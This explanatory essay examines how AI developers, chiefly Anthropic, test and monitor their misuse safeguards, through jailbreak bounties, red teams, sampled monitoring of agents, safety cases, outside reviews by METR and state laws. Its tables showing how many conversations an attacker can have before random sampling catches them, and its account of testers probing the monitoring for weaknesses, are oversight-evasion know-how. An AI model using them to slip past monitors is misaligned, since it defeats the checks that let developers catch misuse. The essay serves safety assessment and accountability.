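The table shows some of the rates that ai.rud.is lists for Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents inside the company. This monitoring is meant to detect misbehaving models, but the same arithmetic applies to people who misuse a model. The right-hand column is calculated on the assumption that the monitor selects conversations at random.

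| Share of conversations reviewed | Conversations an attacker can have before the chance of a review reaches 95% |
|---|---|
| 25% | 11 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| 0.02% | About 15,000 |

If a monitor checks a random 0.2% of the answers given through one route, an attacker who needs 300 answers from that route has a 55% chance that the monitor checks none of them. The developer should therefore sample most heavily where an attack would do the most harm, but still sample some answers from every route in case it has misjudged where that is.

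A reviewer can also miss what is in the sample. Anthropic's system has a second stage that removes false alarms before AI researchers review roughly 50 cases a week. According to thezvi, this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the true alarms. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. thezvi points out that this is less comforting than it sounds, because it means Anthropic already knew of worse ones. Anthropic has since fixed some of the new weaknesses. It has also extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of AI agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

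Reviewing conversations one at a time can miss a harmful project spread across many of them, because each part may look harmless. Anthropic reports that it caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time. Partly for this reason, it is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, so nobody can review those conversations later if a filter turns out to have been off.

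### Learning from outsiders and from changes

Developers can find some safeguard failures more easily by looking outside their own systems. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a red team keeps working after release and searches social media and black markets for new jailbreaks. The developer also buys a jailbreak if its price falls to what a novice might pay. This threat intelligence can find methods that people sell, share or boast about, but not attackers who keep their methods to themselves.

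Failures at other companies can also show a developer what to check in its own safeguards. According to thezvi, Anthropic had run one evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. The company discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Anthropic says it disclosed its safeguard failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps.

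Developers also need an alert whenever someone changes a filter, its threshold or its list of exemptions, so that they can repeat the relevant tests, as Anthropic did after retraining Fable's biology filter. Faults can also arise without a deliberate change. For a few days after Fable 5's launch, a bug on one product weakened a different safeguard, one that makes the model's output less useful for training a copy of it.

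An alert triggered by changes would probably have missed the contractor gap, because the filters had never run on that traffic. Exemptions that expire unless someone renews them would have been more useful, because an engineer would have had to ask, perhaps every 90 days, why the contractors had one. Anthropic is now building stronger controls to prevent its employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards.

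### How quickly the developer has to act

Once a developer knows that a safeguard has failed, the damage depends on how long the repair takes. Clymer and colleagues assume in their safety case that the developer can correct the problem within one month of seeing the risk rise. They call this figure an arbitrary placeholder, which a real developer would replace with its own cautious estimate.

A simulation with the uplift model tests whether a month is enough time for a developer to act after its safeguards suddenly fail. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working. The risk crosses the threshold three months later, so a developer that needs one month to act has two months to spare.

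The risk in such a simulation rises gradually because attackers still have to carry out their projects. In the invented Heron example used earlier, attackers work for one, three or six months. Suppose Heron's safeguards had blocked all useful help until a jailbreak appeared, and everyone with a project under way then began to use it. An attempt that finished a month later would have had only one month of help, however long ago it began.

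| Months since the jailbreak appeared | Successes, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 2.06 |
| 6 | 2.60 |

If the threshold were two successes a year, the rate would cross it just before the end of the third month. A developer that repaired the filter after one month would keep the rate at or below 1.16.

But attackers keep what they have already learned. That one month of access adds about 0.2 expected successes in total, and roughly four-fifths of them come after the repair, when the projects finish. For comparison, a year without AI produces 0.26. A developer that checks only whether the current rate is below the threshold could therefore allow several such months and underestimate the harm they add.

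The reasoning fails for harms that happen quickly. Clymer and colleagues' two-week minimum for a misuse attempt suits a biological weapon better than a cyberattack. If Heron's attackers needed only two days and the developer took 30 days to respond, the risk would reach its full level two days after the jailbreak appeared and stay there for four weeks. Even the daily retraining in Clymer and colleagues' example would be too slow against an attack that takes an afternoon. For fast harms, the developer needs safeguards that keep working without repair, or a way to cut off access within minutes.

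The one-month allowance also depends on when the month begins. In the main claim, it begins when the developer identifies the rising risk, although a footnote includes the time needed to notice it. The difference matters greatly in the case of Anthropic's contractors, where the filters were off for eleven months. Clymer and colleagues cover such lapses with a separate claim that the safeguards "will be kept in place" for as long as people use the model. The evidence for that claim comes from the checks on routes, logs and settings, and red-teaming before release adds very little.

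### What misuse reports reveal

Developers also learn how their safeguards perform from real attempts at misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) presents selected cases from December 2025 to August 2026. For each case, the company tries to judge how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of the attackers' work. The people involved ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propaganda groups, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO (2026). In one case, someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful, and Anthropic's systems blocked the request.

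The biological cases are notable because such disclosures are new. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* that, according to Anthropic, no company had yet publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its platform to develop biological weapons. Before these disclosures, outsiders could not tell whether nobody had tried or whether companies had not disclosed attempts.

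A blocked request shows that a safeguard worked once. Developers can learn more from cases in which attackers got help before they were stopped, such as the attacks that Anthropic caught only by looking across many requests. In these cases the filters failed and a later check succeeded, so the developer can see which requests the filters should have caught and how long it took to notice the attack.

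Reports of misuse don't give a failure rate, because they can include only the misuse that somebody detected. Suppose a company reports 40 cases. If it detected 80% of all misuse, it missed 10 cases, but if it detected only 20%, it missed 160. A rise from 40 reported cases to 60 the next year could be due to more misuse or better detection.

The method of detection also affects what a company finds. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. About 84% of them came from matching files against known images. Matching is good at finding copies but can't detect new images, so the total partly reflects what investigators had already catalogued. A separate classifier for new material accounted for 2,018 reports.

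A company can estimate how many cases of misuse it misses by comparing two methods of detection, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in a second. In an invented example, filters find 60 cases, a separate review of sampled accounts finds 40, and 20 cases are on both lists. The filters caught half of the cases the review found, which suggests that they catch about half of all cases. The total would then be about 120, of which the company found 80 and missed 40. This estimate assumes that the two methods are independent. If both tend to miss the same skilled attackers, the true number of missed cases is higher.

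Another option is to have testers pose as attackers without telling the staff who look for misuse. If the staff detect 30 of 50 mock campaigns, their detection rate is about 60%, so if they have also detected 40 real campaigns, that would suggest a total of about 67. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the testers imitate real attackers, who may be more patient or may use a route that the company has forgotten.

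## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and who checks the decision

A developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable by comparing its estimate of that risk with a threshold, the highest level of risk it will accept. Suppose Heron's developer sets its threshold at two expected successes a year. With safeguards that delay each attacker by a month, the estimate is 1.65, so the developer can release Heron generally. If the estimate were 2.35, the developer would have to strengthen the safeguards and test them again, restrict Heron to customers it has vetted, or withhold the model. If vetting cut the number of attempts by a fifth, the estimate would fall to 1.88 and a restricted release would meet the threshold.

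The developer should set the threshold before it sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose one that the model meets. The threshold also needs a margin for error, because the figure of 1.65 is based on an expert's guess of 100 attempts a year. With 125 attempts, the figure would be 2.06.

Most frameworks describe levels of risk in words, so Clymer and colleagues start by converting these levels into numbers. Their hypothetical developer then aims to reduce the risk from a dangerous model to that of a less capable model that has no safeguards and belongs to a lower risk class.

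### The claims in a safety case

The simplest safety case argues that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. Once tests show that it has the ability, the developer has to argue that the safeguards reduce the danger enough. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the top claim (C0) is that the model, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk above the threshold. It depends on all of these claims:

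| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| C1: The model can push the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one pathway | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| C2.1: The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Its written policies |
| C2.2.1: The main red-team test does not overstate the safeguards | Four supporting claims, described below |
| C2.2.2: The estimate of the time lost to bans is not too high | A separate red team, with experts' adjustments for illegal methods |
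| C2.2.3: The uplift model does not understate the current risk | Experts' judgement |
| C2.2.4: Nor does it understate the risk if the safeguards suddenly fail | Experts' judgement of the simulation's assumptions |
| C2.3: The estimated risk a month from now is below the threshold | The estimate, compared with the threshold |
| C3: The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's policies, and the view that no outsider is likely to remove them |

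Four further claims support C2.2.1. The test requests must be representative, and the safeguards under test must be no stronger than those in use. The model must behave in the test as it does with real users. The testers must be more competent on average than novice attackers, with comparable resources and good incentives (C2.2.1.4). As evidence for this last claim, the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, makes sure they own no shares in the company, pays them large sums for success and gives them at least as much information as an attacker would have.

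If the red team is weaker than real attackers, C2.2.1.4 is false. Suppose Heron's testers needed a month to get past the safeguards, but real attackers need only a week. Expected successes would then be 2.35 a year instead of 1.65, which puts Heron over the threshold. The main test would overstate how well the safeguards work (C2.2.1), so the evaluations would no longer limit the risk (C2.2). The top claim would lose its support, even if the claims about pathways, response times and keeping the safeguards in place were all true.

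This claim is harder to defend than it was in 2025. It compares the average tester with the average novice, but the best of thousands of novices may be far better than the average tester, and may publish what they find. Automated attackers have also outperformed bounty hunters against Anthropic's filters. A novice with such a system could do better than a tester hired for personal skill.

The evidence for C3 is that no outsider is likely to remove the safeguards, which does not cover failures inside the company. At Anthropic, an internal setting left the filters off for its contractors' traffic for eleven months. A developer could instead use the checks on routes and logs as evidence for C3.

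Expert judgement appears in most rows of the table. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Writing it up as a safety case lets a critic see which judgement to question and how much of the argument depends on it, but the parameters remain just as uncertain.

### Judging that a standard has been met

In its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic argued that it had met its qualitative standard of putting "significant obstacles" in attackers' way. Besides its filter tests and red-teaming, it offered evidence about how long repairs would take. The company could train a classifier against a newly reported jailbreak in 30–40 minutes and evaluate it in another one or two hours, although deploying it could take days. If an attack revealed a fundamental weakness, a new kind of defence could take weeks or months.

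Anthropic then considered seven ways in which someone might get sustained help with a weapon. It thought the most likely was a publicly known universal jailbreak, and predicted that a highly effective one would be available on no more than 10–20% of days. It judged the other six routes unlikely. For example, someone who wanted to buy a secret jailbreak would need a seller who had found it well before the bounty hunters did and sold only to people who wouldn't report it. The buyer would also risk detection.

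The 10–20% figure depends on how often people publish jailbreaks and how long each one lasts, and it does not come from the company's tests. If every repair took five days, the prediction would allow roughly 7 to 15 public jailbreaks a year. Anthropic had measured parts of the repair process, but it could only guess how many jailbreaks people would publish for a type of filter that few AI systems then used. It gave no probabilities for the six routes it called unlikely. The conclusion that Anthropic had met the standard therefore depended on its reading of the standard and its judgement of how attackers would behave.

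### Rating the risk from known weapons

In February 2026, Anthropic rated its own models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

The evidence about danger included a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on a grading rubric, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio of 2.5 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for its ASL-3 protections, and every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic applied the protections anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them. It did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model as of February, because it reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need the protections.

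Anthropic reported that it knew of no universal jailbreak of its safeguards that had become public since May 2025, which was better than it had predicted. Contractors who searched private forums and black markets had found none either, though the company acknowledged that they might not have gained access to the right places. More than 100 active hackers a month took part in its bounty, which paid up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had fixed every jailbreak it learned of except the most recent, but more slowly than it had hoped.

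The company relied on judgement twice in going from this evidence to a rating of "very low". It kept the May 2025 report's assumption that attackers need sustained help, and it chose the rating without calculating a probability from the jailbreaks it had found. A reader therefore cannot tell whether "very low" means one chance in a thousand a year or one in a million.

The rating also depended on who was exempt from the filters. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. Anthropic was also willing to offer unfiltered models on secure US government networks to any authorised user with a Secret or Top Secret clearance. It considered misuse of an exemption "unlikely, though not implausible".

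Anthropic regularly sent the same test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform to check whether all three blocked the same content. These tests did not reveal that the filters were off for contractors. After discovering that gap, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because of the operational failure, although the filters were no worse at recognising dangerous requests.

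### Probabilities for new weapons, and a new threshold

Anthropic's August report also gave rough probabilities that groups would make and use weapons more dangerous than any that exist. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to make one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. The overall range, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times higher, as it would be if there were ten such groups.

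Even the top of this range, about 0.2% a year, seems too low to thezvi, partly because Anthropic itself considers it likely that some states already run secret weapons programmes. The expected harm could be large even at that probability. Anthropic cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and a 0.2% yearly chance of a loss that size is an expected loss of $32 billion a year.

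None of the three factors measures a safeguard. If Anthropic doubled the time needed to get past its filters, someone would have to judge how much that lowers an attempt's chance of success. The company rated this risk "low" with substantial uncertainty, but the probabilities give little information about how much its safeguards contribute.

Between its two reports, Anthropic also changed the threshold for this danger. According to The Next Web, it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such attackers significant help, which would have met the old threshold, but do not meet the new one.

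The new wording may be justified, since almost any useful research tool gives experts some help. But a threshold protects against wishful thinking only if developers don't loosen it when a model approaches it. thezvi accepts that developers should sometimes relax their rules, but argues that the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is now, especially when an upcoming event prompts the change.

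### A release that depends on safeguards

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that the company at first considered the model too dangerous to release. It said it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. Two months later it launched a new model of that class in two forms:

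| Model | Who could use it at launch | Main protection against misuse for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Selected defenders and providers | Restricted access |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | Everyone | Filters that pass hacking requests to a weaker model |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | Restricted access |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the case for releasing Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to a small group depends on the filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government.

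Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on its hacking tests with the filters on, but those tests included no attempts to evade the filters. An outside partner tried harmful requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Participants in a bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. If all hours of testing were equally likely to produce one, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 330 hours, at 95% confidence. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing, which suggests that an hour of expert work is more likely to produce one than an average hour in the bounty.

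From this evidence Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were "robust enough for a general release", though it did not claim that nobody could get through. Its goal was to make any remaining jailbreaks take enough time and effort that it could detect them before people used them at scale, so the decision also depended on monitoring. Anthropic judged that 1,000 hours and the institute's partial progress met this goal. It did not specify in the announcement what result would have led it to withhold Fable 5 from the public.

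Anthropic compensated for some of the uncertainty by making the filters broad, so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". As a result, the filters also blocked some harmless questions from biologists. Starting with broad filters is cautious as long as the developer tests for missed attacks each time it narrows them.

The evidence on biology was close to the threshold. In one exercise, Anthropic gave the model to six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, and asked them to protect a crop from an invented disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist did better than all three with a specialist in plant disease. The pairs had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic still judged that the model did not replace world-class experts in most respects, because it was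 weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors. Anthropic called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

Anthropic rated the risk of new weapons from this model as "low, but higher than for any previous model". It also wrote that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. The filters don't protect against that. Anthropic still called the risk low because it assessed that such states were not making this a priority. That judgement about the states' intentions could become wrong without any change to the model or its safeguards.

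A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can reverse a release. Anthropic later suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and then restored it, without giving a reason in its notices. The limited evidence from use is also encouraging. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped up to August, and only one case involved a model of this class. The aim in that case was to copy the model's abilities, not to make a weapon or attack a network. However, Fable 5 had been available for less than three months.

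### Two other routes to a decision

GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI had to conclude in its September 2026 assessment that the safeguards "sufficiently minimized" the risk. The outside firms had found no serious jailbreak, and OpenAI had added protections against the ones its own searchers found. After such repairs, someone still has to judge that the undiscovered attacks are few or difficult enough.

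Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes from capability tests that the model had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels, so the release did not depend on proving that safeguards worked. On biological and chemical weapons, the company's evaluators found that the model gave accurate and occasionally actionable information, but generally not enough detail to help attackers significantly. The company had to judge when "occasionally actionable" information becomes significant help. If it set that threshold too high, it would have released a dangerous model without the test of safeguards that its framework would otherwise require.

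### What outside reviewers can see

Outsiders check these decisions by attacking the system or by reading the developer's argument. The UK AI Security Institute mostly attacks systems, and it has no power to approve or block a release. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's August report that the institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels. If so, finding few jailbreaks through the bounty is weak evidence that they are rare.

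METR has done most of the published reviews of developers' arguments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report on the risk that a model might sabotage the organisation using it. Anthropic (2025) says it also asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on a later report about Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence "generally clearly represented", with some places where more analysis would help.

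METR was more critical of the February 2026 Risk Report. It reviewed the section in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), which had seen non-public material, wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion", and cited significant problems with the argument's rigour. The conclusion could still be right even if the argument for it was weak. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", though the review may not have been the cause.

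These reviews show that an outsider with confidential access can find faults in a developer's reasoning and publish them. But the reviews concern misbehaving models and automated research. METR did not review the February report's argument about chemical and biological weapons, where the misuse safeguards matter most. By August, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask for an outside review of the whole Risk Report, but according to The Next Web it had not.

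Anthropic gave an instance of its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and began by disclosing the model's conflict of interest. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair. A model can check a draft against far more internal records than a visitor could read in a day, but its review can't replace an independent one, since Anthropic trained the model and chose what it could see.

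METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and assessed its risks before release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes this work and a plan to assess whole companies regularly and combine the results into a public overview of the industry. The plan covers the risk of people losing control of AI, but nobody has announced an equivalent for misuse safeguards.

### What the law requires

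Four sets of rules affect these decisions, and they differ in how much they demand of the safeguards and of outside checks:

| Rules | What they require of safeguards | Must an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Robust enough under attack, with remaining risks that the developer judges acceptable | Outside evaluators must usually test the model, but nobody has to certify the judgement |
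| California's SB 53 | A published account of how the developer reviews whether they are adequate | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A published safety framework | Yes, through annual independent audits from 2028 |

The European Union's AI Act requires the providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with weapons and cyberattacks. Companies can sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply. Signatories promise that their safeguards will be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, must include a safety margin, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

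A signatory explains that judgement in a report to the European Commission's AI Office, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold. The signatory must also get qualified independent evaluators to test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched for evaluators and found none. The AI Office can ask questions and demand changes, but a signatory does not need its approval to release a model. The Code comes closest of the four to requiring a safety case.

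SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they consider the adequacy of their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and how they use third parties to assess how well the safeguards work. The law does not specify how good the safeguards have to be. With each new model, developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how far third parties were involved, though a developer could comply by stating that none were. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

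Anthropic says its Risk Reports are not designed to cover everything such laws require, and that it addresses legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been a direct test of whether the safeguards were adequate. Later amendments replaced this ban with duties much like California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

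SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its framework could confirm that the filters ran on every product as promised, which would have been useful in the case of Anthropic's contractors. But a company whose framework accepts weak filters could still pass such an audit.

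### How much to publish

Publishing risk assessments lets outsiders hold a developer accountable for its claims. Anthropic had published its forecast about public jailbreaks and its February rating, so readers could see that the forecast had held up and that the company had to correct the rating. Publication can also lead other companies to check for similar faults, although The Next Web found in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

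The argument against publishing is that attackers read these documents too. Cryptographers try to design ciphers that stay secure when the enemy knows everything except the key, a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. A filter has no key, so publishing details of its weaknesses reduces the protection it gives, because anyone who knows which wording it misses can use that wording. A list of the most promising routes to a weapon could also help someone who had not thought of them, even if every filter worked.

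Secrecy also limits what readers can check. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic quoted its own requirement to make "a compelling case" that it had mapped the threats, then stated that the details were internal. In February, Anthropic listed eight ways someone might get sustained help but blacked out the seventh, so readers can't tell whether the safeguards stop it.

Much of what an assessor needs would be of little use to an attacker. An assessor can judge how strong the evidence is from the hours testers spent, their skills and access, the share of traffic the filters covered and the dates of past lapses, none of which shows how to get past the safeguards. A developer can hold back other details until it has fixed the problem, as security researchers do with software flaws. Anthropic, for example, disclosed its contractor gap in August, after the gap had closed in April. Working jailbreaks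 and detailed threat scenarios should go only to reviewers who can be trusted with them.

Somebody other than the developer should then judge what it left out, because a developer may redact information for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Anthropic removes commercially sensitive information when it believes the public benefit doesn't justify publishing it, and asks the reviewers who see the full text whether the redactions are appropriate. Mythos 5's review of the August report objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident that it could have described in general terms. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, but a developer must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full text for five years.
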